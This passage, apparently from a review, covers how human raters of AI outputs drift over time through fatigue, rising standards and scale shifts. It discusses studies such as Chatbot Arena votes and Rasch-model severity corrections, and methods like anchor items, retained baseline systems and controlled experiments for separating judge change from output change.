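MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers in several earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on. Trainers would do this if they judged against current behaviour, but also if they got tired, and we can't tell these explanations apart just from how often people gave feedback.

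In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested what affects how much feedback people give. University students watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and pressed one key to reward a move and another to punish it. In the first experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching the agent, while 30 thought they were commenting on a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one. Some of the researchers had expected the teachers to ease off as soon as the agent played reasonably well.

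In the second experiment, the researchers made some agents deliberately play worse whenever the trainer's feedback became less frequent. If trainers had been giving less feedback because they saw little to correct, the bad moves should have led them to give more. Across all 79 students, these agents received feedback no more often than an agent that always played its best. Among students who had trained their agents well, they received it somewhat more often, but the groups had only 10 and 16 students, and the difference did not meet the usual standard of significance (p < 0.1). This is only slight evidence against fatigue as the whole explanation, partly because even a bored trainer might respond to a sudden run of bad moves.

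In the full sample, agents that misbehaved on purpose learned significantly less than those that always played their best, so showing judges bad outputs to keep them alert may reduce learning. Knox and colleagues suggest that ratings of poor moves may not help an agent choose between good ones, or that the misbehaviour may have frustrated trainers and made their feedback worse.

Their results also show that the advantage function is only a rough model of how people give feedback. With a correct V, total praise should equal total criticism, because an agent's actions average out to its usual behaviour. In the 95% row, for instance, 19 ratings of +0.3 balance one of −5.7. In both experiments, however, students gave more reward than punishment. Perhaps they kept rewarding good moves after they became routine, or were slow to notice that the agent's usual play had improved.

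Instructions can also change the feedback trainers give. In their first experiment, Knox and colleagues asked students to respond whenever the agent made a good or bad move. In the second, they asked students to respond if they felt it was necessary. Students in the second experiment gave less feedback, even in the group whose agent behaved as before. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that the kind of feedback can vary with the task and the trainer, and that instructions can alter it. A change in a project's guidelines could therefore be mistaken for a change in its judges.

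### Choosing images and sounds over many generations

Researchers in interactive evolutionary computation have longer experience with a single judge. A program produces a set of images or sounds, called a generation, and a person rates them or picks favourites. The program combines and randomly alters the preferred ones to make the next generation, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied.

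*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, calls human fatigue the field's biggest remaining problem. Fatigue usually limits a search to 10 or 20 generations, which is only 200 to 400 ratings at the common size of 20 images per generation.

Takagi describes several tests of ways to make rating less tiring. People can't reliably distinguish 62 points from 63, so using a 100-point scale takes extra effort without any benefit. In user tests, a scale with five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue. In simulations, the coarser ratings slowed the search noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, long after most people would have stopped rating.

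Boredom also affects raters. In tests where people rated different ways of processing a speech recording, using the same recording throughout made the versions easy to compare but bored the listeners. Using many recordings at once was less boring but made the versions harder to compare. The best solution was to use one recording within each generation and change it for the next. A chatbot developer could similarly have raters compare two answers to the same prompt and vary the prompts between rounds.

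Other remedies worked less well. Sorting outputs by a model's prediction of the person's preferences did not significantly reduce fatigue, and neither did a faster search method in a face-drawing task. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) lists later approaches, such as sharing the work among several people or letting a model of the user's taste make some of the selections. Using a model saves effort but gives users less immediate control, and the model may follow their latest choices too closely or not closely enough.

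People who feel tired don't necessarily rate inconsistently. Takagi cites simulations in which fluctuations measured in people's ratings had little effect on the search. But these searches only have to reach a region of good outputs, not a single best one, because outputs that a person can't tell apart count as equally good. Later generations descend from a few favourites, so more of their members are likely to look or sound alike. People may then respond less to the remaining differences because they can't see or hear them.

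### Ratings that restart with each generation

Takagi also warns that users rate each output relative to the others in its generation, so the same image can get different marks in early and late generations. Wang and Takagi (2005) point out in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics* that the best image of an early generation may be worse than the worst image of a later one. A model that learns the user's taste from all the ratings would then treat the shift in scale as noise.

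Their solution is to show a few images again in the next generation and measure how far their ratings move. Suppose three images were first rated 5, 4 and 3, and are now rated 3, 2 and 1. The scale has shifted down by 2 points, so a new image rated 4 counts as 6 on the old scale. This corrects a shift that affects all the images equally, but not the stretching of the scale that Cooper and Yamagishi saw when listeners heard only good voices.

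Wang, Wang and Takagi (2006), in *User Fatigue Reduction by an Absolute Rating Data-trained Predictor in IEC*, tested the correction with simulated users on seven mathematical problems. On all seven, the search found better solutions faster with corrected ratings than with raw ones. However, the simulated users were programmed to rate each generation on a fresh five-point scale. The results therefore show how a shifting scale can harm the search, but do not measure how much real people's scales shift.

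In the 2005 simulations, a model trained on recent ratings also did better than one trained on all of them, particularly without the correction. This is another reason to doubt that keeping every earlier comparison, as Wolf and colleagues advise, suits judges whose standards change.

A small user test of the method is hard to interpret. Five women searched for fashion images over five generations with each of two systems, and six others judged the results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the new system found more suitable images, but if the definitions given for their results table are taken literally, the old system did. The old system also had no model of the user's taste, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of the correction. Four of the five searchers felt more satisfied and less tired with the new system, though the researchers acknowledge that fatigue is hard to measure.

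### Picking a best image in every round

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a more recent method for training image generators, has a person both judge images against a standard and compare them within each round. The person labels each image in a batch good or bad and picks the best of the good ones. The system learns a measure of similarity from these labels and rewards each image for its closeness to the best one. It also starts the next batch from random noise close to the noise that produced the good images.

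Three people each trained their own copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion on four prompts. For each prompt, they judged 64 images per round for eight rounds, or 512 in all. The table shows the average share of images that met the prompt's requirements.

| Prompt | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 80.7% |
| A black cat sitting inside a cardboard box | 42.2% | 75.0% |
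| Narcissus by a spring, with its reflection | 40.6% | 91.2% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41.2% | 99.5% |

Picking the best image should become more useful as the model improves. When 99.5% of images are good, a batch of 64 will often contain no bad ones, so the labels give the system almost nothing to learn from. The person can still pick a favourite, and applying a higher standard equally to every image won't change which one they pick.

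One of the researchers' tests supports this idea. On the narcissus prompt, the model succeeded 78% of the time when they trained it with a reward of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones, 82% when they rewarded similarity to the average good image, and 91% when they rewarded similarity to the best image. The choice of a single best image therefore seems to have added information that the good and bad labels lacked.

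But relying too heavily on one favourite makes the images less varied. When every new image of the cat started from noise near the previous best, the average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 75.0% when only half did, and training was more likely to settle on a mediocre result. With less variety, many images in later rounds would also be almost equally good, so the choice of the next favourite would be more arbitrary.

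HERO finished in fewer rounds than Takagi says it usually takes for users to tire. On a harder task, drawing normal hands, the researchers raised the success rate from 11.9% to 34.2% with 1,152 judgments over nine rounds. An earlier method had needed about 5,000 judgments to reach 33.3%. In all these tests, the images changed as the person gained experience, so we can't tell from the success rates whether anyone's idea of a good image had shifted.

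## Testing for a changed judge and keeping later ratings useful

To find out whether judges have changed, researchers need to keep the outputs fixed and control what the judges have seen before. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses votes on unchanged chatbots but doesn't control what the judges had seen before.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast these 1.26 million blind votes between May 2023 and August 2024. They could prefer either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1%.

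The share of ties did not change, and throughout 2024 the stronger model won about the same share of the votes that had a winner. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, so contrast with the previous outputs is an unlikely cause.

But nobody recorded which other chatbots these people had used. The average quality of the models on the site also rose almost perfectly in line with the date, so anything else that changed over those months could be responsible.

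### An experiment with controlled histories

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* proposes exposing some people to stronger AI and others to weaker AI, then having everyone rate the same saved answers. With some additions, this experiment could distinguish between the rival causes.

The researchers would save answers from an early and a late version of a chatbot. They would also copy some sound answers and plant an error in each copy. Some errors would be obvious and others buried in a long answer, and no judge would see both copies. They would then assign judges at random to three groups:

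- The improving group rates outputs from each new version in order, over eight weekly sessions.
- The steady group rates the same number of outputs over the same period, all from the early version.
- The fresh group only learns the task and takes the tests.

In each test, judges would mark saved answers from 1 to 10, say whether each is acceptable, and choose the better answer in each of several pairs. They would see some pairs again a few days later with the answers in swapped positions. Everyone would take the test before the eight weeks, right after them, and after a further two weeks' rest, with different answers each time.

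The steady group matters because the improving group gets practice and becomes tired as well as seeing better outputs. If the steady group differs from the fresh group, the rating work itself has changed the judges. Any difference between the improving and steady groups comes from the quality of the outputs they saw.

The table shows how each cause should affect the improving group's judgments of the saved answers, compared with the steady group's. Fatigue should affect both groups, so its row compares them with the fresh group.

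| Cause | Mean mark | Discriminability | Decision criterion | Choices on repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gaps between new outputs | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Full scale | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Higher reference point | Lower for all answers | Same | Same or stricter | Same |
| Stricter criterion | Same | Same | Stricter | Same |
| Closer reading | Lower for flawed answers | Higher | Same | Same or more consistent |
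| Desensitisation | Early and late answers closer together | Lower | Little change | Less consistent |
| Fatigue | Could go either way | Lower until the judge rests | Could go either way | Less consistent until the judge rests |

If the cause is smaller gaps or a full scale, the judges haven't changed, so the three groups should agree. If the scale is full, all three will give the late answers marks near 10.

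The Arena votes don't show whether voters wanted more from an answer or noticed more of its faults. The planted errors help distinguish the two, because judges would reject more of the flawed answers in either case, but more of the sound ones only if they had become stricter.

### Reading a set of results

The numbers in this table are invented. A lower threshold is stricter.

| Group | Mean mark, early answers | Mean mark, late answers | Planted failures rejected | Sound answers rejected | d′ | Threshold | Same choice on repeated pairs |
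|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 6.0 | 8.0 | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Steady | 6.1 | 8.0 | 83% | 16% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 79% |
| Improving | 5.0 | 7.1 | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 80% |

Here the improving group rates every answer about one point lower than the other groups do. It catches more failures but also rejects nearly twice as many sound answers, so its ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed. It still rates late answers about 2 points higher than early ones, and it repeats its choices as often as the other groups.

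These judges have raised their standards but can still see improvements, and they are no noisier. To show that they punish failures in particular, we would need to see the planted failures lose more marks than the sound answers, and a general drop of one point doesn't show that.

Suppose instead that the improving and steady groups both rejected 69% of failures and 31% of sound answers, and repeated only 65% of their choices. Their d′ would be 1.0, half that of the fresh group. If their d′ recovered after the two-week rest, fatigue would be the likely cause, and the developer should shorten the sessions.

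### Estimating severity along with quality

Few projects will run such an experiment, but many could estimate how harsh each judge is from ordinary ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, do this with the many-facet Rasch model, a method that examiners have long used:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

P_k is the probability that judge j gives output n a mark of k on question i, such as how accurate the output is. θ_n is the output's quality, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on that question, and ρ_j is the judge's severity. τ_jk is how reluctant the judge is to move from a mark of k − 1 to k, which allows for judges who avoid the ends of the scale.

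If θ_n − δ_i − τ_jk is 1, a judge with a severity of 0 picks the higher of the two marks 73% of the time, and a judge with a severity of 1 picks it 50% of the time. Under the model, a 5 from a harsh judge can therefore be evidence of the same quality as a 6 from a lenient one.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 judges, who scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 methods, including several language models and human writers. T5 had the highest average mark of the language models. After the model's adjustment, two language models trained on human feedback ranked above T5 and the human writers. An unusually severe judge who kept to the middle of the scale had scored summaries from one of the two.

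The ranking changed more than severity alone should cause. Most judges scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh judge should have lowered every method's average by a similar amount. The researchers fitted the model separately for each method, so the same judge could have a different severity for each, which may explain some of the change. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

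The method works only if different judges rate some of the same outputs. If one judge rates only early outputs and another only late ones, nobody can tell a harsher judge from worse outputs.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show how overlap between reviewers can reveal an improvement hidden by a stricter reviewer. A company's reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of an AI agent conducting job interviews between March and August 2026. A second reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw average stayed flat, but the average adjusted for reviewer rose by 0.53 standard deviations.

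A single severity score per person would have been too simple here, because the new reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher about delays in the agent's replies but only 0.13 harsher about the structure of the conversation. He also reported fewer critical failures than his colleague.

### Severity that changes over time

The formula above gives each judge one severity for the whole project, so it can't show drift. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each judge a separate severity for each period t:

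ρ_jt ~ Normal(ρ_j,t−1, σ_j)

A judge's severity in each period follows a bell curve centred on their severity in the previous period, with standard deviation σ_j. The more a judge's severity tends to change between periods, the larger σ_j is. Linking neighbouring periods makes the estimates more accurate, because a few odd ratings in one week no longer look like a sudden change of standards.

However, the model can't separate better outputs from a shift in every judge's severity. Suppose quality rises from 1 to 2 while every judge's severity rises from 0 to 1. Quality minus severity is 1 in both rounds, so the marks look the same however many ratings the developer collects. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this limit in their data, where a drift in both reviewers' standards would look like a change in the agent.

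Uto assumes that the quality of everything being rated follows one bell curve with an average of 0. This is reasonable for candidates sitting an exam. With an improving chatbot, the assumption would bias the estimates towards attributing higher marks to more lenient raters instead of better outputs.

Anchor items solve this problem because their quality can't rise. A project therefore needs some outputs that several judges rate in the same round and some that are rated again in later rounds.

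### Anchor items

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 scientists rated the same control idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without knowing it would return. On average, they rated it 0.44 points higher out of 10 the second time (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), so if anything they had become more lenient. Ratings of the AI's ideas rose by 0.29 points, but subtracting each scientist's change on the control idea turned that gain into a loss of 0.16 points.

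They conclude that the AI's apparent improvement was not real. But the interval around the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it doesn't rule out a real gain of 0.29. Subtracting one noisy rating from another adds noise.

With only one anchor item, a scientist's rating of it had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change was real. If the errors are independent, this threshold falls in proportion to the square root of the number of anchors, so with 25 anchors it would be about 0.9 points. The single anchor already took up one of the seven ratings in each survey. The researchers did not add more because the survey took 20 to 30 minutes and they worried about fatigue.

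Speech tests can use two anchors at once, such as the clean recording and the fixed poor example in the codec tests by Lechler and Balić. In their method, MUSHRA-1S, listeners rate one system at a time. The researchers suggest keeping the scores of the two fixed points constant when tracking systems over a long period. One way is to set the poor example to 0 and the clean recording to 100:

adjusted score = 100 × (score − poor example) / (clean recording − poor example)

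Suppose listeners first give a system 60, the poor example 30 and the clean recording 90. Years later, they give the system 55, the poor example 20 and the clean recording 90. The system is halfway between the two fixed points both times, so its adjusted score stays at 50. Using two fixed points corrects for both a general shift in ratings and listeners stretching the scale, which isn't possible with only one.

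In a test of four similar codecs, MUSHRA-1S scores differed by at most 0.53 points out of 100 from those of the standard method, which presents all the systems together. MUSHRA-1S has no limit on the number of systems, whereas the standard method becomes tiring online with more than five or six. MUSHRA-1S needs at least six responses per recording, and about 15 for greater precision. Lechler and Balić didn't retest the same listeners months later, so using MUSHRA-1S to correct for rising expectations remains a proposal.

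Anchors don't remove every context effect. Rescaling can't repair a reversal like the one between Stablecodec and ESC, which followed a change of anchor. Judges may also remember an anchor and repeat their old mark, which would hide a change in their standards. Using several anchors of different quality, and replacing a few at a time, would reduce both risks.

### Keeping an older system in the test

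Developers can also keep a whole system fixed and have it answer new prompts in every round. The Arena data allow a good test of this method because they include 18 unchanged models with enough votes to follow separately. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them. For each model, the researchers used pairs that didn't include it to estimate the monthly shift, then subtracted that shift from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall, so the drift was mostly but not entirely shared across models.

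*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers include the systems they compare against in their own listening test instead of quoting those systems' published scores.

This requires extra ratings in every round, and the older system eventually becomes too weak to be informative, as GPT-4o would have if Meta's chatbots had kept improving. The older system also has to remain available. Saved answers avoid that problem and keep the prompts fixed.

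A developer may not want to correct for all of the drift in raters' standards. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did a year ago, ratings corrected to the old standard will hide a real shortfall. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* recommends reporting both the corrected and the current figures.

### Ties, harder prompts and repeated reviews

The Arena voters' rising standards were visible only because the site had separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". A form that forces a choice doesn't record whether the judge found both answers excellent or both unacceptable. Developers can ask how strongly the judge prefers an answer, allow a tie, and ask separately whether each answer is acceptable. This takes the judge a little longer. It mainly helps diagnose problems, since using preference strength improved Meta's reward model only slightly.

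Harder prompts help when good systems have become hard to tell apart. Cooper and colleagues note that difficult test sentences and direct comparisons can both reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary marks. But hard prompts take longer to judge, and a developer who replaces all the old prompts can no longer tell whether a fall in marks comes from the prompts or the judges. Keeping some old prompts in each round avoids this second problem.

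Having several people review each output is the most expensive of these remedies. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five judges per output, but warn that this isn't enough if separate groups of judges never rate the same outputs. In Meta's experiment, training on one judgment per pair worked about as well as training on unanimous judgments from three people.

A project can collect fewer ratings by having only some outputs reviewed more than once. If three people review 100 of 1,000 outputs and one person reviews each of the rest, the project needs 1,200 ratings, compared with 3,000 if three people reviewed every output. The shared 100 can show how judges differ if every judge rates some of them.

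### Written critiques

When two answers both deserve a 9, a developer can't learn from the scores what to improve, but might learn it from a written comment. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals, who compared chatbots' answers to questions about companies. A language model then revised the answers in two ways, using either the written critiques or only the professionals' votes for the best answer.

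Another 100 professionals rated the results for 50 questions without knowing which version was which. The original winning answers averaged 6.87 out of 10, the critique-based revisions 7.33 and the vote-based revisions 7.29. Both types of revision scored significantly higher than the originals, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

The professionals also said how much more work their preferred answer needed. When they preferred a critique-based revision, they said it needed no more work 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the originals and 41% for the vote-based revisions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.55). Each percentage covers only the cases where that version was preferred, so the three percentages are based on different sets of answers. On this evidence, written critiques are useful but haven't proved better than votes.

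Revising answers that were already excellent seemed to make them worse. Originals that averaged 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Some of this loss is probably due to chance. Each answer had only about ten ratings, so some originals reached the top group partly because they happened to get generous ones, and their revisions would not have had the same luck. Ling and colleagues suggest revising only answers that fall below a set standard.

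Writing a critique took less than five minutes, while an expert needs an estimated two to four hours to write a reference answer. But about a third of the suggestions for improvement were blank or no longer than five words.

### Fresh judges

Replacing the judges should remove fatigue and boredom, but it won't restore the earlier standard if people's expectations come from the AI they use elsewhere. On the Arena, a newcomer's first recorded vote on a given pair was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023.

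New judges may also lack the skill to recognise late improvements. In the finance study, professionals who said a question was relevant to their job rated the critique-based revisions 0.53 points above the originals, compared with 0.29 points for the others. Ling and colleagues report no test of that difference, but a developer who replaced experienced judges with less experienced ones could measure smaller gains even if the outputs were improving just as much.

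*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends practice rounds with feedback, and short tasks to limit fatigue. The practice outputs should be the same in every round, because the first outputs people see can set their standard for the rest. Each new judge also has a severity to estimate, so new judges should overlap with existing ones for at least one round.

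### Consistent answers to the wrong question

All these checks are meant to detect judges who change, but even a judge who never changes may not be reporting a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's harmfulness ratings of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One judge gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

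An anchor item would not reveal this, because its wording never changes. The judge could react to the same words the same way every time and look perfectly reliable. Developers would have to reword some of the repeated items to find such cases.

Rewording doesn't help when judges understand the question differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each person's ratings may stay consistent for months.

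Strict instructions can make judges agree and still produce poor measurements. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who defined television violence so precisely that their judges agreed closely, but the resulting categories grouped *America's Funniest Home Videos* with the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking every judgment for these problems would be too expensive. They suggest repeating or rewording a small subset, but nobody yet knows how large that subset needs to be, or whether giving less weight to inconsistent judges produces better reward models.

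Developers can also check ratings against a measure that isn't a rating. Zhang and Esposito counted support requests from people whom the AI agent had interviewed. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about other technical problems, which agrees with the improvement the researchers found after adjusting for the reviewers. The mix of applicants was also changing, and some people may be more likely to complain than others, so the requests support the finding that interviews improved but don't show by how much.
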